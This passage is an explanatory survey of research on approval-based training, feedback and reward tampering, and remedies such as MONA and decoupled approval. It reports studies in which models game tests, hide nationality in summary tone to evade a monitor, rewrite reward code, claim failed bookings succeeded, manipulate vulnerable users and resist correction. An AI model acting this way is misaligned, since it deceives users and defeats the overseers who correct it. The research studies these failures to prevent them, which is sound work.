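Arthur can also influence its own training data. A designer can't record imagined ratings, so a working Arthur must learn from some real ones. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that, before each action, has a very small probability of consulting a human, and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. If Arthur has spent a year talking to Hugh, those conversations have shaped the opinions behind his occasional ratings. No single action gets a higher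 rating for changing Hugh's opinions, but Arthur learns the new opinions and acts on them. Decoupled approval, in which the person rates a different action from the one the agent takes, is one attempt to keep an agent's influence out of its feedback.

### An overseer who knows less than the agent

Hugh may be calm, careful and free of Arthur's influence but still lack information that Arthur has. Christiano's example is an overseer who wants an AI to create original art but can't tell an original painting from a plagiarized one. Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls the problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. In its notation, the agent produces an action y, the overseer gives it a reward B(y), and U(y) is how good the action is by the overseer's standards. The agent has a reason to do its best only if B(y) takes account of everything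 the agent knows about U(y). An agent that has copied an obscure painting knows where it came from, but an overseer who doesn't may give the copy a high reward, even if the overseer is the better critic in every other respect.

An approval-directed agent may act badly even if it doesn't prefer bad actions. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* explains that many strategies may look good to the overseer, and if some of them are bad, the agent may arbitrarily choose one of those.

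The *informed oversight* article discusses a natural remedy, which is to show the overseer the agent's thinking. The overseer would then have to understand how the agent thinks, so the method may not carry over to agents with a different design. Christiano also raised the possibility of training the agent to explain each action, and rewarding it for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. If an agent plagiarizes a painting, and admitting this adds 3 points for informativeness but cuts the painting's rating from 9 to 2, the agent gets a higher reward by not admitting it.

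Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, asked why Hugh couldn't give a low rating to any action he doesn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent barred from taking them would be less useful than its competitors. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gave the example of an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design based on an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

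Dai also proposed that Hugh ask how much he would approve of an action if he had thought of it himself. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions generally understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. Hugh might not understand why an action found by training works.

Christiano and Dai's longest disagreement concerned computer security. Christiano imagined a user who rewards an AI whenever it looks as though nobody has attacked the user's network. The AI searches for actions that will lead the user to conclude that there was no attack, and some of these may just hide one. Dai objected that this wasn't the agent of the 2014 essay, whose overseer approves an action only if he can foresee its good consequences. Christiano agreed that they had been mixing up several proposals, but said that the risk can also apply to agents whose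 overseers rate every action in advance. People often expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before, and Christiano thought that agents would be less competitive if their overseers gave up this kind of reasoning. If an earlier action only seemed to work because it fooled the attack detector, the overseer will approve more actions like it.

Dai pointed out that a person working without an AI could make the same mistake, by trying many defences and repeating the one that happened to blind the detector. That seems right, so approval-direction doesn't create this problem. But an AI that tries a million defences is far more likely than a person to come across one that blinds the detector.

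Dai also worried that an agent could mislead its overseer without ever thinking about deception. Training favours whatever thoughts lead to high ratings, and thoughts about an unrelated topic might happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. An overseer who inspected the agent for plans to deceive would find none. Another researcher answered that training changes a system slowly, so an overseer could inspect successive versions and retrain from one that predates the problem. Dai was less sure that future training methods would always be so gradual.

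### MONA

Google DeepMind researchers later turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine what they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA gives it credit only for its own immediate reward and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

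$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a) \,\right]$$

In this formula, s_i is the current state, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer thinks will help later. This addresses a weakness of short horizons. Carroll and colleagues illustrated it with clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but later loses the user's trust. An overseer who foresees that loss can give clickbait low approval, so the recommender doesn't need to plan ahead.

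Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. The proof follows from a causal diagram in which no arrow leads from later states to any reward for the present action. The agent does have an incentive to control the approval it receives for the present action. Their example is making a human rater think that the action will lead to desirable outcomes.

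The researchers tested MONA in three settings, without human raters. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and the code earned reward according to the share of tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on thorough held-out tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

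In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's finances indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The model earned +1 for the rewarded decision and -1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4.

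The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than that, even though the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Given two applicants who both earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it praised the Welsh one for a very low debt-to-income ratio and warned that the English one had very little disposable income. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationalities. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without this change.

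The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. A neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this trick in two of three trials. An agent trained with MONA learned to push in one box, even when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. In a simpler version of the agent, lengthening the planning horizon made the trick more common.

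These results are good evidence that shortening the horizon removes the incentive for multi-step schemes. They are less direct evidence about manipulation. Writing easy tests and blocking a camera both corrupt an evaluation, as persuading an overseer would, but nobody's beliefs or preferences changed in these experiments.

The method can reduce performance. In theory, MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval perfectly measures an action's future value under that policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval measures value under the expert's policy. But real overseers will miss some good ideas. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 the researchers did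 not recommend MONA for the systems of the day. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

MONA also does not prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief can earn a high rating for that reply alone, and in the programming setting the model could have written code that listed the expected answers. Developers can make the steps smaller so that an overseer can evaluate each one accurately, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small they would have to be for a very capable system. The method does not guarantee that longer schemes never appear, either. An agent may begin one because its first stage happens to score well, or pursue a scheme that its training never rewarded.

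### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried an apparently sensible alternative: they passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone again, because the fixed model responded to that encoding. Approval based on how promising a summary looks had created no incentive to do this.

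The researchers arrange the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The agent can't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognize |
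| Asks a prediction market or a research team | The forecasters may foresee a high reward without saying that a trick produces it |
| Finishes the task and sees what reward results | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any trick that also works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

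The prediction market shows how a better-informed forecaster can make the problem worse. In the loan setting, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the traders expected it to succeed.

A developer would often have to train a model to supply the approval, and such a model makes mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies this problem with five kinds of approval for the box-pushing grid. The oracle gives exact approval, calculated from a policy that does the task as intended. Two other versions distort the oracle, one with random noise and one with a deliberate misspecification. The remaining two learn from examples. Each uses one model to estimate how likely an action is to belong to the intended behaviour and another to estimate how likely it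 is to belong to the camera trick, and the difference between the two estimates becomes the approval. One of these learned versions also calibrates the estimates so that they correspond better to real frequencies.

Heath confirmed from the DeepMind team's released data that the ordinary agent used the camera trick 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and oracle approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. In Heath's own runs, the best agent with learned approval never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It presumably just failed in most of the remaining episodes.

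Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has few opportunities to block the camera first. Heath acknowledges this and expects that longer training could either teach the agent the task or bring back the camera trick.

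## Feedback tampering

The approval in Heath's experiments was sometimes wrong, but the agent had no way to change it, whereas an agent that works among people often can. *Feedback tampering* means making feedback more favourable by influencing the people or process that supplies it. An assistant tampers with its feedback if it gets its user hooked on games and the ratings go up, or if it gets the user to skip the survey after a bad day.

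### Code, inputs and feedback

Feedback tampering is one of several ways to collect reward without doing the task, and a remedy for one may not prevent the others. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver. To extend the example, suppose that a program rewards the car when the GPS places it at the destination, and that the manufacturer updates this program using passengers' ratings.

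| Problem | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the reward code | Changes the program that calculates the reward | The car alters the program so that it always pays the maximum |
| Feedback tampering | Influences the people or data that train or update the program | The car talks passengers into higher ratings |
| False inputs | Makes the program calculate from false information | The car uses a GPS bug to appear at the destination while standing still |
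| Gaming | Exploits a mistake in what the program rewards | The car speeds because the program pays for early arrival and ignores safety |

Kumar and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming using two assumptions that designers often leave unstated. Feedback is *secure* if the system receives exactly what the overseer supplied, and *accurate* if that feedback matches what the overseer really prefers. Tampering makes feedback insecure, while gaming exploits inaccurate feedback. They imagine an AI that manages an economy and is rewarded based on economic indicators. If the indicators leave out something people value, the AI can game them by sacrificing it. The AI tampers if it changes how surveys count the unemployed so that the reported rate falls while just as many people are out of work.

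These categories are fairly clear for software but harder to separate when a person does the evaluating. A forged booking confirmation gives the user's judgment a false input. Changing what the user enjoys is more like rewriting the reward function, and flattery may do a little of both. Kumar and colleagues don't try to separate a distorted report from a changed preference, because both affect training in the same way if they produce the same ratings.

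What counts as tampering also depends on the designer's expectations, not just the mechanics. In Everitt and colleagues' definition, the designer expects the reward function to match the intended one under certain conditions, such as the system leaving the code alone and letting users correct it. The system tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. The list may be short for a program, but for a human overseer the designer has to decide which ways of changing the overseer's mind are acceptable. That decision requires most of what a definition of manipulation would have to provide.

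In tests, language models have tampered with code and inputs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks with increasing opportunities for gaming. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, and only after training that the review describes as artificial. Retraining them not to game the tasks did not eliminate the behaviour.

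*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in small grid environments, including one where an agent waters tomatoes but can also distort its own view so that they look watered. GPT-5-mini collected 13.26 points of observed reward but scored 3.41 on the hidden measure of how well it did the task. The prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the reward, so part of the gap may come from confusion about the task.

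### Causal influence diagrams

Whether a system has an incentive to tamper depends on the routes by which its actions can affect its reward. A causal influence diagram shows these routes. It has a square for each decision, a diamond for each quantity the system is scored on, and a circle for each other relevant variable. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it decides.

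*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't have an incentive to control illness because the decision doesn't affect it.

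Carey and colleagues proved a general rule for diagrams with one decision. Influencing a variable X can be a means to a higher score only if a path of arrows runs from the decision D through X to the score U:

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$$

The rule that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues published in 2019 required only the part of the path from X to the score. Under that rule, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it cannot do so. Farquhar and colleagues' proof about MONA relies on the absence of such paths.

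A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. If no path runs through X, the system cannot raise its score by influencing X. If there is a path, the system might or might not gain, because an arrow means only that one variable can affect another. For example, if a user gives every reply five stars, a chatbot gains nothing by cheering them up, even though a designer would reasonably draw an arrow from the user's mood to the rating.

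*Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that for any diagram containing such a path, at least one way of filling in the numbers creates the incentive, though others may not. The proof makes each variable on the path copy the one before it and sets everything else to zero, so the score equals the decision.

Ruling out an incentive also requires a correct diagram. If the designer forgets that a chatbot's tone affects its user's mood, the diagram will lack an arrow from tone to mood, and the designer will wrongly conclude that the chatbot has no such incentive.

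To apply the rule to tampering, Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time t as R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. An action can then affect the next reward along two paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The designer wants the agent to earn reward only through the state of the world. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can also earn reward through Θ, so the diagram allows for an incentive to change Θ. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob's outlook plays the same role as Θ.

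### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through this incentive in a small grid world. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designer wants it to gather diamonds. At each step it receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each θ is either +1 or -1, and stepping on its tile on the grid flips its sign. At the start, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. A user stands next to the agent's starting point, and if the agent walks over the user's tile, both θs change to their intended values. The designer assumes that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the tiles that control the reward.

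| Reward function in force | One diamond in the goal area | One rock | One of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial (rocks +1, diamonds -1) | -1 | +1 | 0 |
| After the user's correction (rocks -1, diamonds +1) | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| After tampering (both +1) | +1 | +1 | +2 |

A standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so its best policy is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect both. Stepping once on one tile is enough to do this, whether or not the agent has met the user. With a rock and a diamond in the goal area, the agent receives 2 points per step for a result worth 0 by the intended measure.

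The tiles are a reward function only because the designer regards them as one. An analyst who saw just the grid and the points would conclude that the agent had found the best route.

### Planning with the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed a remedy while designing agents that could rewrite their own code. The agent evaluates its plans with the reward function that it has now, even for times when a different one will be in force. At step k, it replaces the first of these sums with the second:

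$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

In the grid world, the agent's current reward function rewards collecting rocks and penalizes collecting diamonds. Flipping the diamond tile would lead the agent to collect diamonds later, which scores lower under the current function, so the agent gains nothing by flipping it.

The agent's reward function may still change, and the agent will then plan with the new one. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then start pushing the rocks out again. The agent's behaviour depends on whether it accounts for such reversals when it plans.

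If it does, it resists correction. It can foresee that it would remove the rocks after meeting the user, which would be a loss under its current reward function. Its best policy is to gather rocks and avoid both the user and the tiles. This is an example of AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will generally try to preserve their own goals.

When planning, the version of the agent that does not resist correction assumes that its current reward function will govern all its later choices. Meeting the user does not change the value of its plans, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. In the grid world, it walks past the user, receives the correct reward function, and gathers diamonds as intended, but this result depends on the user being in the right place.

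Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the versions depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. A developer may also get one version unintentionally through their choice of learning algorithm. Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, may take them into account.

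For an assistant that serves a person, the resistant version leads to reward lock-in, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot. The other version would let Charlie change his mind. It might still turn Derek into a poet, but it would stop encouraging him once he hated being one.

These results rest on three assumptions:

- The reward function is *private*, which means that it affects the world only through what the agent does.
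- It is *state-based*, which means that it scores the state of the world and not which reward function the agent will have.
- It is *uninformative*, which means that it carries no information about how the world will develop.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function if it is private and state-based. For an agent that anticipates changes, all three assumptions are needed, and even then it has an incentive to preserve the function.

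The assumptions are plausible for a program on a server but much less so for a person's judgment. A user's preferences aren't private, because the user acts on them. If an assistant could finish its work faster with the user's passwords, making the user more trusting would help it do well even by the user's present standards. People's preferences aren't state-based in this sense either, because people care about what they will come to want. A smoker, for example, may want to stop wanting cigarettes. Planning with the current reward function can therefore remove the incentive to change people to get higher ratings, but leave an incentive to change them when doing so helps with the task.

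Evaluating plans with the current reward function also doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false inputs, because doing so leaves the function unchanged. In a second grid world, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its camera images. An agent that has taped a picture to the lens can still believe, correctly, that the goal area is empty. But the reward function must then be able to interpret those beliefs. A human overseer has the same difficulty when trying to tell whether an agent plagiarized a painting.

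Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that treat feedback as evidence about the intended reward, and agents that use the reward function a harmless baseline policy would have produced.

### Feedback that passes through the world

All these designs change how an agent plans. Many systems don't plan explicitly but simply learn from whatever feedback reaches them. Kumar and colleagues model this with a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*, which adds a faulty channel between the overseer and the agent. At each step the agent takes an action A_t and submits a query K_t, such as a question about how good some action would be. The overseer answers with true feedback D, but the agent reads a possibly corrupted version:

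$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

Here δ is the overseer's rule for answering and c is the corruption; the agent's designer can choose only δ. The corruption depends on S_{t+1}, the state after the action, so an action can distort the feedback about itself. In ordinary training, the query is always about the action the agent takes.

*REALab*, the simulation platform that Kumar and colleagues built on this model, stores the latest feedback in the distance between two blocks instead of using a separate reward channel. The blocks are in the same 3D room where the agent collects apples, and the agent can push them or carry them off like any other object. Moving one block distorts a single reading, much as a good mood might raise one rating, while moving the other distorts every later reading, as a lasting change in the user's standards would.

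The blocks are a crude substitute for a person. They can shift all readings but can't raise the ratings of only particular actions. An agent can also collect apples without ever noticing the blocks, whereas an assistant can hardly help its user without affecting that person.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a small change to how an agent learns. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the overseer to rate the other. The rating changes only the probability of the rated action. As with Arthur, each rating is supposed to reflect an action's long-term consequences, so the agent optimizes each one without considering future ratings.

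Suppose an overseer rates doing the task 10 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 50 to the next rating the agent reads. With plain approval, the agent asks for a rating of the action it takes. It reads 10 after doing the task and 0 + 50 = 50 after tampering, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupled approval, and an agent that at present chooses each action half the time, four cases are equally likely:

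| Action taken | Action rated | Rating the agent reads |
|---|---|---:|
| Task | Task | 10 |
| Task | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Task | 60 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 50 |

The ratings of the task average (10 + 60)/2 = 35, and those of tampering average (0 + 50)/2 = 25. The task leads by 10 points, the same lead it would have if the agent could not tamper. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the averages would be 55 and 45, and the lead would still be 10.

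The general proof covers any corruption that adds the same amount c to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. The algorithm changes the policy in proportion to the rating multiplied by ∇log π(k), the direction that makes the rated action k more likely. On average, the change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

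The second term splits into a product because the agent chose the action that produced c independently of k. Its last factor is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \sum_k \pi(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k) = \nabla \sum_k \pi(k) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. An offset that is the same for every action therefore cancels out, leaving only the effect of the overseer's true ratings. In the example, the average change in the log-odds of choosing the task, before scaling by the learning rate, is 2.5 with or without the corruption, while under plain approval it is -10.

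The offset cancels only on average, so a single reading may be far off. Independence can also fail. Uesato and colleagues tried the idea with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. When the estimates happen to favour tampering, the agent tampers more often and also asks about tampering more often. High readings then coincide with questions about tampering, even though neither causes the other, and the estimate for tampering stays too high.

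The researchers corrected this by giving more weight to ratings of actions that the agent was unlikely to ask about. In a two-action test, the corrected algorithm favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none with plain approval.

### Testing decoupled approval in 3D

Uesato and colleagues also trained neural networks in REALab. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

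No human rated anything. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, and it did not penalize tampering as such. The results for the versions that adjust the policy directly, as in the proof, were:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Plain approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
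| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The return is the number of points the agent actually earned from apples. The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's 6% may well be accidental too.

Plain approval, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement. An agent that optimizes only its next rating has no incentive to cross the room to a block. It tampered when gathering apples happened to bring it close to one, and decoupling removed that remaining incentive. The size of the improvement from plain approval is hard to interpret, though, because the approval agents learned from a network that could already do the task, while the standard agent had to learn it from rewards. The Q-learning versions showed the same pattern,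 with tampering in 26% of episodes under plain approval and 12% under decoupled approval.

The researchers also tried penalizing a standard agent whenever a trained detector recognized tampering, but the agent eventually learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognizing tampering, which is its main advantage if tampering may take forms nobody has thought of.

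In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, a Llama model that summarized news articles learned to give itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. When measured accuracy was the reward, the model's accuracy reached about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grade didn't affect the reward, its grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

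Removing the grade from the reward eliminated much of the inflation but left the model overconfident. Africa and Ting could do this because they had another measure of quality. A developer who relies on human approval usually has no other measure, and so has to keep using a signal that the system can influence.

### Actions that raise their own ratings

The proof for decoupled approval fails if tampering raises some ratings more than others. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if taking it raises its own ratings. They think their assumption that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount is too strong for many real settings.

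Persuasion can easily change how a user rates some replies relative to others. A compliment that puts a user in a good mood may raise the ratings of all replies about equally, and this effect cancels out when replies are compared. But a reply that convinces the user that warnings are condescending raises the ratings of replies without warnings and lowers the ratings of replies with them, so the chatbot learns to leave warnings out.

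Whether the failure occurs depends on how often the agent already tampers. Suppose that in the earlier example, tampering now adds 50 only to ratings of tampering itself, and that the agent tampers with probability p. The task is always rated 10. Tampering is rated 50 if the agent has just tampered and 0 otherwise, so its average rating is 50p. Training favours the task as long as 50p is less than 10, or p is below 0.2. Above that, training makes tampering more common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval may still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

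Rarity gives less protection if the persuasion lasts. Once the overseer believes that tampering deserves a 50, they will rate it 50 whether or not the agent has just tampered. Every later rating of tampering then rewards it, so drawing the actions separately no longer helps.

In REALab, asking about an action doesn't move the blocks, but a person normally has to read a chatbot's reply to rate it. If the reply is persuasive, asking for a rating exposes the person to that persuasion. Decoupling can keep the effects of an earlier reply out of the rating, but not the effects of the reply being rated.

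A system can also skew what it learns from ratings without influencing the people who give them. Developers often collect preferences between a model's own answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, in response to certain prompts, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred the answers containing "AI" because they were better, and human raters did the same. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself: between answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

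A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers, instead of using reinforcement learning, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same selection method also increased brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation.

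Decoupled approval would probably not prevent this, because the actions it submits for rating also come from the agent's own policy. The ratings are honest, and there is no offset to cancel. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons eventually slowed the spread of the word, but it also slowed the improvement in the answers. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their main model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

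## What language models learn when trained on human approval

The raters in Hahm and colleagues' experiment judged honestly, and the model did nothing to influence them. Chatbot users are easier to influence, because they often bring the chatbot their own problems and rate it moments after reading its advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users who rewarded lies or dangerous advice, and the models learned to lie and to give dangerous advice.

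Studies can show that people's ratings create an incentive to manipulate, that a model learns to act on that incentive, or that the model's behaviour changes real people. Hardly any study shows all three, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. They put it in four kinds of conversation:

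| Conversation | What led to good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-like talk with a user tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
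| Questions about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote openings for 128,000 conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself played most of the users and supplied their ratings. The researchers collected conversations with the model, trained it on the best-rated ones as good examples and the worst-rated ones as bad examples, and then repeated the process with the updated model.

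Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This supports the premise that training finds the manipulation an objective rewards, at least in simple cases. The method samples replies at random and reinforces the ones that earn good ratings, without searching for clever strategies. The original model gave almost no harmful replies outside the advice conversations. The researchers suspect that slight differences between acceptable replies were enough to steer training towards harmful ones. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

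The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so none of this required planning far ahead, and MONA would leave much of the incentive in place. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

The experiment shows that models can learn the behaviour, but it can't show how often real users would reward the same replies, because the researchers built the incentive into the simulation. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice conversations are unrealistic, and they did not test their models on real people because that would have been costly and possibly unethical. They point instead to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which used human judges and found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead annotators into accepting wrong answers to factual and programming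 questions.

### When two users in a hundred are vulnerable

Many people with a drug problem would rate a chatbot poorly for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy conversations into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group who preferred sound advice. The descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the groups.

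The rarity of gameable users gives little protection against harmful replies. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. Giving this reply to everyone lowers the average rating by 0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96 points per conversation, so training would discourage it. But giving it only to gameable users raises the average by 0.02 points. Nothing offsets this small gain, so the highest-scoring policy treats the two groups differently.

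Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. The researchers ran standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts don't justify it. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. To find the harm, an inspector would have had to look at conversations like those in training, which the developer has but an outside tester usually does not.

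Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A chatbot normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal their moods, opinions and weaknesses in conversation. Developers who switch from annotators' ratings to users' ratings get cheaper and more personal feedback, but their chatbots can then learn to use these details to single out vulnerable people.

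The researchers also took a model trained with 10% gameable users and without written reasoning, and had it write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. It rarely stated a harmful aim. Such reasoning may not be evidence of an intention to manipulate, because a model's written reasoning need not match the process that produces its replies.

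### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety training to training on user ratings had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, which in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

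The researchers had more success with vetoes. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed it from the training data if the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. They tried giving this model a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale on which any score above two led to a veto. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of removing them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version worked best in every setting.

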